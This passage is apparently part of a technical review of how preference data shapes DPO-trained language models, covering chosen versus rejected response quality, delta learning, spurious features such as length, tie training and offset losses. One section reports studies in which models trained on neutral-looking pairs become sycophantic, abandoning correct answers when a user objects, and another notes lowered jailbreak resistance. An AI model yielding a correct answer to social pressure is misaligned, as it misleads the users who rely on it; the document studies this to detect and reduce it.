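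$$\sigma(\hat r_a - \hat r_b) = \frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b) + \pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

Inverting σ turns this into a statement about the margin:

$$\hat r_a - \hat r_b = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

Giving every response an implicit reward of $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, plus a constant, satisfies this equation for all pairs at once. The implicit reward is also $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the best policy is

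$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here is the calculation for three possible responses with β = 1:

| Response | Reference | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen ÷ rejected | Reference × ratio | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
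| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

B becomes less likely even though it is equally common among chosen and rejected responses, because some of its probability moves to A. At β = 0.1, the value in Pan and colleagues' experiments, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power. The optimum then gives A a probability above 99.99%, though real training stops well short of that.

Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the rejected distribution $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the trained policy is exactly the chosen distribution. They also show that DPO approximates supervised fine-tuning when the chosen responses are fixed and the current model keeps generating the rejected ones. They argue that the rejected responses matter less, because two quite different rejected distributions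 can give similar ratios wherever good responses lie.

The formula doesn't settle the matter in their favour, though, because it contains only the ratio. Suppose A is the best answer and a strong model already gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The chosen responses come from a weaker model (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the rejected ones from an even weaker one (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Imitating the chosen responses would lower the probability of A towards 50%, but the DPO optimum at β = 1 raises it to 82%. In principle, then, a model can learn from two responses that are both worse than its own.

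### Improving the chosen response or worsening the rejected one

Pan and colleagues tested their view on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and had a reward model rank them from best to worst. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on different combinations:

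| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the chosen response moved the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by at most 2.9. But training on even the poorest chosen responses doubled the starting model's score, which was more than half of the largest gain.

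A better chosen response also widens the gap, so this experiment can't separate the two. A second experiment varied them independently, using the reward model's scores:

| What changed | Chosen response's score | Gap | Win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better responses, large gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 | 8.7 |
| Better responses, small gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 | 7.1 |
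| Wider gap, identical chosen responses | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 | 1.4 |
| Wider gap, identical chosen responses | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 | 0.8 |

Each extra point of quality in the chosen response raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, while each extra point of gap between the chosen and rejected responses raised it by 0.3 to 0.9. Improving the chosen response while holding the gap fixed means improving the rejected one by the same amount. The experiment therefore shows that improving both responses helps a lot and that worsening only the rejected one helps little, so developers have little reason to search for worse rejected responses.

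The effect is much clearer on AlpacaEval than elsewhere. Of the seven models in the first UltraFeedback table, those trained with the best chosen responses scored 79.0% to 80.8% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The others scored 78.6% to 79.5%, and the starting model scored 76.8%. A reward model picked the chosen responses, and AlpacaEval's judge probably scores many of the same qualities highly.

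Pan and colleagues also replaced 10% or 20% of the pairs with partly on-policy ones. To make each new pair, they generated eight responses to a prompt with the starting model, took the one the reward model scored highest, and paired it with the stored chosen response. The higher-scoring of the two became the chosen response. When the stored chosen responses were good, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with 10% replaced and 39.2 with 20%. When they were poor, it rose only from 25.8 to 27.7 and 27.4. A small amount of on-policy data therefore helped more than any widening of the gap, but it didn't make up for poor chosen responses. With the good responses, it also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, by about two points.

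### Learning from two weaker models

A toy experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows that DPO can push a model far beyond its training data. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three sections reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three sections in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one instead raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word in bold. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three sections on both sides left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

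No training response had close to 81 sections, so the model had learned to write more sections and went beyond the examples it was trained on. This is hard to reconcile with another of Pan and colleagues' theorems, which holds that a training step can't change the probability of a response missing from the dataset. The theorem treats every response as separate, so it doesn't account for the generalisation between responses that Kim and colleagues observed.

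General quality is harder to extrapolate than the use of bold type. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model, so no chosen answer was beyond its existing ability. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2, and supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the three results fall in the order the hypothesis predicts.

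The main experiment used the same starting model as Pan and colleagues, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Two small models from one family answered each prompt, and the larger model's answer was always the chosen one. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Chosen model (own score) | Rejected model (own score) | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 57.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B (45.8) | Qwen-2.5-0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
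| Llama-3.2-3B (55.5) | Llama-3.2-1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B (57.5) | Qwen-2.5-1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Pool of strong models, GPT-4o labels | Same pool | 63.0 |

The last row is the original Tülu 3 dataset, whose GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. The cheap recipe's 63.4 is the best of five random seeds, so its lead means little, but matching the expensive dataset is still notable. Labelling by model size also introduced less noise than expected, since GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels and training on GPT-4o's own labels for the same pairs gave 62.9.

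However, Qwen-2.5-3B does well on MATH, a set of competition problems, scoring 63.1 where the starting model scored 31.2. The Llama pair is a cleaner test. Llama-3.2-3B scores 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the starting model's 76.0, yet training on its answers raised the starting model's score to 81.5. Training on the weakest pair also helped, although its chosen answers came from a model 11.4 points worse on average.

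To see what made a pair useful, the researchers built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap in grades until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Better chosen responses helped until they roughly matched the level of the model being trained, and further improvement added little. Training on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter model and either the 32- or 14-billion one left the model worse than before. In those two cases, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training. Both were much better than what the model could write, so making the rejected one less likely may have suppressed good behaviour.

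#### Why two bad teachers can help

The theoretical part of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* studies logistic regression, a simple classifier whose accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the true ones, $\theta^*$. A student learns to prefer labels from one teacher to labels from a less accurate one. On average, each update moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with $\theta^*$. The student starts to improve if

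$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, s$$

The left side is the useful signal, which is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are poor. The term $s$ on the right measures how closely the errors in the teachers' difference line up with the student's errors. With many parameters, unrelated errors barely overlap, so $s$ is close to zero. If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of teacher pairs help the student once there are more than 2,000 parameters.

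The gain may be small. If none of the errors overlap, this student improves from 80% to only about 80.2% when training stops at the ideal moment. With indefinite training it falls to about 57%, because its direction becomes the difference between two poor teachers. The theorem therefore explains how weak pairs can move a model in the right direction, but not gains of several points in language models.

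#### Later tests and a gap in the wrong direction

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, repeated the idea with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The best single pair of weaker models improved its average by about 4.7 points on reasoning tasks and 3.0 on tasks that require searching for information. The search gains came from a preference loss with a supervised component, because DPO alone had damaged the format of the model's search steps. Supervised fine-tuning on a weaker model's chosen responses made Qwen3-8B worse on the search tasks. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, had less success. Across several student models, pairs from just two models did worse than pairs from a mixed pool, which they attribute to stylistic differences between the two models.

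A larger model isn't better in every respect. Qwen-2.5-3B is easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests, than Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Training on responses from that pair lowered Tülu's average resistance to jailbreaks from 90.1 to 74.7, while training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. The researchers suspect that the larger model's responses, which the training treated as better, were worse on this measure.

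### Which differences help a model reason?

The average gap between two models is a poor guide to what a model learns from an individual pair of responses. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined individual pairs of long written solutions to mathematics problems. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, to prefer solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model to those from a 3-billion-parameter one, without checking any answers. This improved it about as much as training it to prefer correct solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 to incorrect ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made it worse.

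Lee and colleagues then kept the 3-billion model as the source of rejected solutions and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Scores in mathematics barely changed, but scores in science and coding rose steadily, even though all the training problems were mathematical. They credit the wider gap and advise developers to maximise it. However, the chosen solutions also improved, so their design can't show that the gap caused the gains, and Pan and colleagues would predict the same result.

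Whether the final answers were correct mattered surprisingly little. Lee and colleagues sampled solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model and built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, one for each combination of correct and incorrect solutions as the preferred and rejected responses. All four raised the student's average mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones helped most, but even the reverse helped. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That is plausible, but the gain from reversed labels could also mean that some of the improvement is unrelated to which solution is better. A dataset with random labels would test this.

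To assess the reasoning itself, a judge model graded each solution on five qualities: use of the facts in the problem, overall strategy, whether each step follows from the last, accurate calculation and freedom from padding. For each quality, the researchers selected the pairs with the largest gap. Training on 5,000 such pairs came within 0.65 points of the 60% accuracy on hard mathematics achieved with all 16,500. Selecting by how well each step followed from the last worked most consistently. The full set may have been larger than necessary, so a comparison with 5,000 random pairs would show how much the selection contributes.

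### When a smaller gap works better

Huang and Goyal's DCRM, which divides the reward gap between two responses by their total difference, predicted improvement on AlpacaEval better than the reward gap alone, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.43. Training on pairs that differed more overall tended to produce less improvement, with correlations of −0.51 for the number of edits and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability.

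Their reselection experiment challenges both positions. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses gives the best available chosen response and the widest available gap. Selecting by DCRM from the same five can only match or reduce the chosen response's score and the gap. With Llama-3.2-1B's own samples, it reduced the average gap from 0.042 to 0.036, yet the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.8 to 24.8. With Mistral's samples, the gap fell from 0.021 to 0.018 and the win rate rose from 19.4 to 21.7. These gains are modest and were measured with a single judge, and Llama-2-7B's own samples produced almost no gain. Similarity is also useful only alongside a gap in quality. When Huang and Goyal removed the reward gap from the measure and chose the most similar pairs, Llama-2-7B's win rate was 14.8 instead of 22.4.

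### Do the two positions conflict?

The two studies may disagree partly because they covered different ranges of gap and quality. Pan and colleagues' smallest gap may have been wide enough to reach the plateau that *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* found, in which case widening it further should do little. Their worst chosen responses may also have been worse than what Tülu could write, and under both accounts quality should matter in that case. Neither explanation is certain, because the studies measured quality on different scales and Pan and colleagues don't report their reward model's scores for Tülu's own responses.

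The two studies conflict over chosen responses that are already better than the student's. One found that improving them further had little effect, while the other found gains right up to the best available responses. Both used Tülu-3-8B-SFT as the student, so the student's strength can't explain the difference. The choice of benchmark or the tuning might. Pan and colleagues' strongest evidence is a judge's win rate, while the other result is an average over 11 tests, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Pan and colleagues also used the same β and learning rate for every dataset, whereas the other study searched for good settings for each one.

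When a developer has access to better responses, the evidence favours using them as the chosen ones, especially for a chat model. Delta learning matters most when no better responses exist. In that case, the chosen response has to be truly better than the rejected one, and the pair has to be reasonably free of irrelevant differences.

A decisive experiment would vary the quality of the chosen responses and the gap independently. The chosen responses would range from clearly worse than the student's own to clearly better, and at each level the gap would range from zero to well past the plateau. Each combination would need several source models, a similar amount of irrelevant difference between paired responses, and its own search for training settings. Reversing a known share of the labels would show how much label noise training can tolerate at each gap, and repeating the experiment with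 a weaker and a stronger student would show whether the thresholds move. If Pan and colleagues are right, better chosen responses should keep helping above the student's level, both on tests with checkable answers and in a judge's verdicts. If the delta learning account is right, those gains should fade once the chosen responses match the student's level, and widening the gap should help at every level of quality until the gap reaches the plateau.

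## What unintended traits do models pick up from preference pairs?

The DPO loss falls whenever the policy learns to favour something that chosen responses have more of than rejected ones, such as length, formality or formatting. The researchers deliberately added one such difference in the experiment with bold sections, but ordinary preference data contains many unintended ones. A feature is *spurious* if it helps predict which response was preferred but has nothing to do with what makes a response good.

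Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, calculated how far a policy comes to rely on such features. In their simplified policy, each feature of a response changes its log-probability in proportion to a learned weight. DPO then becomes logistic regression on the differences between the two responses in a pair. Take one feature for quality and one spurious feature, each scaled so that its squared difference within a pair averages 1. Let $\mu_q$ and $\mu_s$ be the average amounts by which chosen responses exceed rejected ones on each feature. Let ρ be the average product of the two differences, which is positive when the spurious feature tends to accompany quality. While margins are small, their solution for the weight that DPO adds to the spurious feature reduces to

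$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_q}{1-\rho^2}$$

The weight on quality has the same form, with $\mu_s$ and $\mu_q$ swapped. If $\mu_q$ is 0.5, $\mu_s$ is 0.4 and ρ is 0.4, the weight on the spurious feature is 0.24 × 2/β and the weight on quality is 0.40 × 2/β. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce the weight on the spurious feature.

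The spurious weight is zero when $\mu_s = \rho\mu_q$, which would be 0.2 in this example. If labels depended only on quality, and the model could measure quality perfectly, logistic regression on unlimited data would give the spurious feature zero weight even though it was more common in chosen responses. Real preference data meets neither condition. Judges reward length and style directly, and in delta learning the label records only which model wrote the response.

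### Style differences between two models

Curci and colleagues derived a simple formula for how well a spurious feature predicts the label when the same two models write every pair. Suppose the chosen model's responses show some feature, such as bullet points, at a rate of $p$, and the rejected model's show it at a rate of $q$, with $p$ the larger. A classifier that sees nothing else picks the response with bullet points and guesses when both or neither have them. Its accuracy is

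$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p-q|$$

The absolute value covers the opposite case, where the classifier should pick the response without the feature. With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the classifier is right 80% of the time without using any information about quality.

An average over the whole dataset can hide a feature that predicts preference. Suppose a feature appears in 90% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones on mathematics prompts, and the reverse on an equal number of coding prompts. Over the whole dataset, the feature doesn't predict whether a response was chosen. Within each subject, it predicts this with 80% accuracy, and a language model can easily tell mathematics from code.

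Drawing responses from a pool of models makes the trained model less likely to learn a feature, such as length, in place of quality, provided that responses from models that often show the feature are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. The trained model can still learn this shortcut if the feature accompanies quality across the whole pool, for example because stronger models generally write longer answers.

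To test this, Curci and colleagues replaced the responses in the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B, a small open model, with responses from a single pair of models. The original responses came from many models and were ranked by a language-model judge. Training on the original data raised the SFT model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Across five single pairs, the average change was −0.14 points, ranging from −0.88 to +0.67. The prompts were the same, but the single-pair datasets had both fewer generators and no judge, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

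The training records fit the shortcut explanation. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, was about 27% higher with single pairs than with the original data, but benchmark scores improved less. If cleaner labels had caused the higher reward accuracy, benchmark scores should have been higher too.

Length was one clue to which response was labelled as chosen. Qwen3-4B's responses were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. Responses from two pairs of OLMo2 models had almost no length bias, but still gave poor results when used to train OLMo2-1B. A classifier was given 11 formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold type and boxed results. For one OLMo2 pair, it ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the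 time. For another pair of models, picked as an extreme case, it did so every time. Formatting was therefore an available shortcut, but these results don't show whether the trained models used it.

Curci and colleagues then increased the number of generators without adding a judge, labelling responses by the general strength of the model that wrote them. The figures are average changes in points over seven benchmarks:

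| Trained model | Single pairs | Seven generators | Nine generators | Original pool and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The seven generators all came from the single-pair experiments, so that column comes closest to isolating the effect of diversity, which is small. However, three large models wrote all the chosen responses and the other four wrote only rejected ones, so any habit the three shared still predicted the label. In the nine-generator dataset, three middling models wrote chosen responses in some pairs and rejected ones in others, which should make a generator's habits less predictive of the label. But most of these nine generators were different models from the seven, and the gains were concentrated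 in instruction-following. Diversity probably helps, but most of the original data's advantage remains unexplained, and the judge is an obvious possible cause.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a trait that most benchmarks would miss. *Sycophantic agreement* is a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and then challenged its answer. The 11 challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook contradicted the answer. The study used 1,000 questions that all 49 of its models had answered correctly, and the sycophantic agreement rate is the share of conversations in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

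They applied the test to the 7-billion-parameter instruction model in the open Olmo 3 family. The model's rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning, 32% after DPO, and 33% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

About half of the roughly 260,000 DPO pairs came from delta learning, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Most of the rest came from a pool of 23 models, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses. When Blank and colleagues trained on each part separately, the delta-learning pairs raised the rate to 38% and the judged pairs to 21%.

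The two Qwen models differ greatly on the same test. Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. To find out whether this difference caused the student's rise, the researchers used nine models from three families as teachers, had them answer the same prompts, and trained 15 new students on different pairs. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Here are some of the results:

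| Chosen teacher (own rate) | Rejected teacher (own rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| OLMo2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
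| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

How much more often the student gives in after training depends more on the ratio between the chosen and rejected teachers' rates than on the chosen teacher's rate. Llama-3.1-8B gives in three times as often as Qwen3-32B, but using it as the chosen teacher raised the student's rate much less, because the rejected teacher paired with it also gives in often. This fits the DPO optimum, which depends on the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions.

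Reversing the labels on the original Qwen pairs cut the student's rate to 0.6%, but that student's accuracy on the full MMLU test was 39%, down from 56% before DPO. Part of the drop came from long-winded answers that hit the length limit before naming an option, a style the student had picked up from the small Qwen model.

The effect also appeared in a second model. DPO on the original Tülu 3 data, which came from a judged pool, lowered Tülu-3-8B's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%, so the prompts can't be responsible for the increase.

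#### Other losses and supervised fine-tuning

Six other losses that train on both preferred and dispreferred responses gave rates similar to or higher than DPO's on the Olmo 3 data, from 32% with APO-Zero to 44% with ORPO and APO-Down. The APO-Down figure is unreliable because nearly half of that model's replies to the challenges contained no readable answer.

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21%, a little under half of DPO's increase. Imitating Qwen3-32B therefore transfers some of the trait. The preference losses had a larger effect, which suggests that the contrast with Qwen3-0.6B also contributes.

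#### Why filtering failed

On their face, the Olmo 3 preference pairs discouraged sycophancy, and a developer who read through them would have found little to remove. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of those. None of the 11 rewarded a model for giving up a correct answer. A language-model judge found that about 6% of chosen responses endorsed a view the user had expressed, as did about 6% of rejected responses. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false view, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

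Blank and colleagues then used the model's internal activations to search for the responsible pairs. They measured how activations on the test questions changed from the SFT model to the DPO model, and looked for training pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction. Other researchers had previously reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% by removing the top 30,000 pairs found this way, but removing 60,000 pairs here did not reduce sycophancy.

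They also tried the reverse, selecting the 25,000 delta-learning pairs expected to teach the most sycophancy. They scored each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Under Olmo 3's own training settings, these pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones.

Both results suggest that the signal is spread thinly over the dataset. But the filtering test was demanding. A random 75,000 delta-learning pairs were enough to raise the rate to 31%, so the full dataset still had far more pairs than necessary after 60,000 were removed. A filter could have found somewhat worse-than-average pairs without visibly changing the rate.

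### What does the teacher correlation show?

The experiments are strong evidence that the choice of teachers caused the rise, because the researchers changed the teachers but kept the prompts and the starting model the same. They don't establish that the teachers' sycophancy was the cause. Larger models in the Qwen3 and Llama families also tend to be more sycophantic, so a student that becomes more like the larger teacher in general would produce much the same correlation.

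The individual results support the two explanations equally. Blank and colleagues report 16 students trained on single pairs of teachers, including the original pairing. For 14 of them, the direction of the effect fits the rule that a student's rate rises when the chosen teacher is the more sycophantic one. The rule that it rises when the chosen teacher is the larger one also fits 14. The OLMo2 pairs support the sycophancy rule, since the 7-billion-parameter model is the more sycophantic of the two and preferring its responses raised the student's rate. The pairs of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B support the size rule, since the larger model is slightly less sycophantic, yet preferring its responses doubled the student's rate. The sycophancy rule has the advantage that the size of the ratio predicts the size of the effect. However, the 15 students other than the original share nine teachers, so their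 results are not independent.

The mechanism is also unclear. DPO's optimum describes responses to the prompts in the dataset, which almost never include a user disputing a correct answer. Something in the answers to ordinary questions must carry over to that situation, perhaps a deferential tone or a readiness to reconsider that is often useful.

The trait is narrower than the word "sycophancy" implies, because DPO changed only the response to vaguer objections. When six other challenges named a specific wrong option, the SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%. Qwen3-0.6B hardly ever gave in to the vague challenges but accepted a named wrong answer 59% of the time, so its low rate on the vague ones is poor evidence that it keeps to correct answers when challenged.

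A better test would use two copies of one model as teachers, with one copy fine-tuned to give in to objections and the other to resist them. The teachers would then have the same size and knowledge, and mostly the same style. If the student's rate of giving in still followed the teachers' rates, their sycophancy would be the likely cause. In the meantime, Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar rates, or using a judge with a large pool of models. The Tülu result supports the second option.

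### Length as the older case

Earlier work had found that DPO greatly amplified a small length difference in the preference data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Chosen responses were slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in HH-RLHF and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them even longer.

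As with sycophancy, inspecting the pairs would not have revealed the length bias, which appeared mainly in responses unlike those in the training data. DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward on responses the trained policy generated.

Park and colleagues corrected it with a penalty. They subtracted α for every token from the reward in the original RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation, which gives

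$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. It may look odd that a longer chosen response increases the term inside σ and so lowers the loss. The effect is to treat part of the preference as already explained by length, which leaves less for the policy to learn. With α = 0.01 and a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the predicted preference is 73% before training begins, and the pair's push on the policy is 0.27β instead of 0.5β. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the push is 0.73β. Training therefore learns most from pairs in which the better response won despite being shorter.

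At the same β, the penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in the win rate as judged by GPT-4, which favours longer answers. The benefit was clearer when the models compared gave equally long answers. In that comparison, a model with the penalty and a small β beat one with no penalty and a large β by close to 20 points on dialogue and 15 on summaries.

Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of dialogue answers in the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked at that point. With the penalty, the win rate kept improving over two epochs and ended higher. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learned the easy feature and then failed to learn harder ones.

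*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes verbosity partly to the loss itself, which is sensitive to response length even without biased labels. Its modified loss shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance. Developers can also control for length in the data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model family, describes capping the length difference between chosen and rejected responses at 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs. Models still learned sycophancy from this dataset, so controlling for length, the best-known spurious feature, doesn't protect against others.

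### Training on ties

A length penalty works because anyone can count tokens. For features without such a simple measure, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose adding *ties*, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features. Each response is equally likely to carry the chosen label, so the average loss on a tie with margin $m$ is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

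This is lowest at $m = 0$, so training on ties pushes down the weight on whatever distinguishes the two responses.

A tie whose margin is already zero has no effect, so some ties are more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) ranked candidate ties by the size of their margin under an ordinary DPO model and kept those with the largest margins. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B had to recommend the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating mostly determined the right answer. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, also pointed to the right hotel in the training data but to the wrong one in the test. The model was right 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second test, safe responses usually had more emojis than unsafe ones during training and fewer in the test. Selection raised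 accuracy in this test from 59.3% to 68.4%.

In both tests the researchers had inserted the spurious features themselves, so they knew what to vary. Real ties also require a judgement that two responses are equally good. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, someone defending the method accepts that ties can't correct a model beyond the best available judgement of quality, but says they can reduce its reliance on signs of quality that are easier to obtain and less accurate. Applying the method to Olmo 3 would be harder still, because nobody has identified which feature of the Qwen responses made the model more sycophantic.

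## What can a preference label say besides which response won?

An ordinary preference label records only which of two responses won. The labeller often knew more, such as that the winner was far better, that the two were nearly equal, or that both were poor. DPO doesn't use this information, so the model must infer which of the many differences between the responses decided the result. Researchers have proposed labels that record more of what the labeller knew, each with its own loss. How useful these labels are depends first on who or what produced them.

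### Who labels, and what do they get wrong?

People make scattered mistakes when they label preferences. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. *ROPO* (2024) gives a range of 20% to 40% across earlier studies, for both human and model annotators. It counts both ambiguous and incorrect preferences as noise, so part of that figure may reflect disagreement rather than mistakes.

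Judge models cost less than human annotators, but response length, style and order systematically bias their judgements. Asking more people averages out individual mistakes, but asking the same judge again doesn't remove its bias. Explicit reward models have the same problem.

Automatic checks compare a final answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. They make few random errors but measure very little. A wrong derivation can reach the right answer, and a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Neither check measures whether the explanation is clear.

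Random errors weaken the training signal, while systematic errors teach the model the labeller's bias. Most of the corrections below address only random errors.

### How much better was the winner?

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed ODPO, which demands a larger margin when one response is much better than the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f(s_w - s_l)$$

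Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are scores from a person or a reward model, $f$ is an increasing function, and α sets the size of the offset Δ. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding random noise to each reward and picking the response with the larger total. In DPO, σ gives the probability that the chosen response has the larger total, while in ODPO it gives the probability that its total is larger by at least Δ. An offset of 1 raises a pair's initial gradient weight from 0.5β to 0.73β.

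Amini and colleagues used a logarithm for $f$, which makes the offset negative when the scores differ by less than 1. In their film-review experiment, negative texts scored between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Pairs with the same sentiment therefore had an offset of −0.69 or lower and an initial push of at most 0.33β, while pairs with opposite sentiments had an initial push between 0.5β and 0.67β. Much of ODPO's benefit in this experiment may have come from giving less weight to near-ties.

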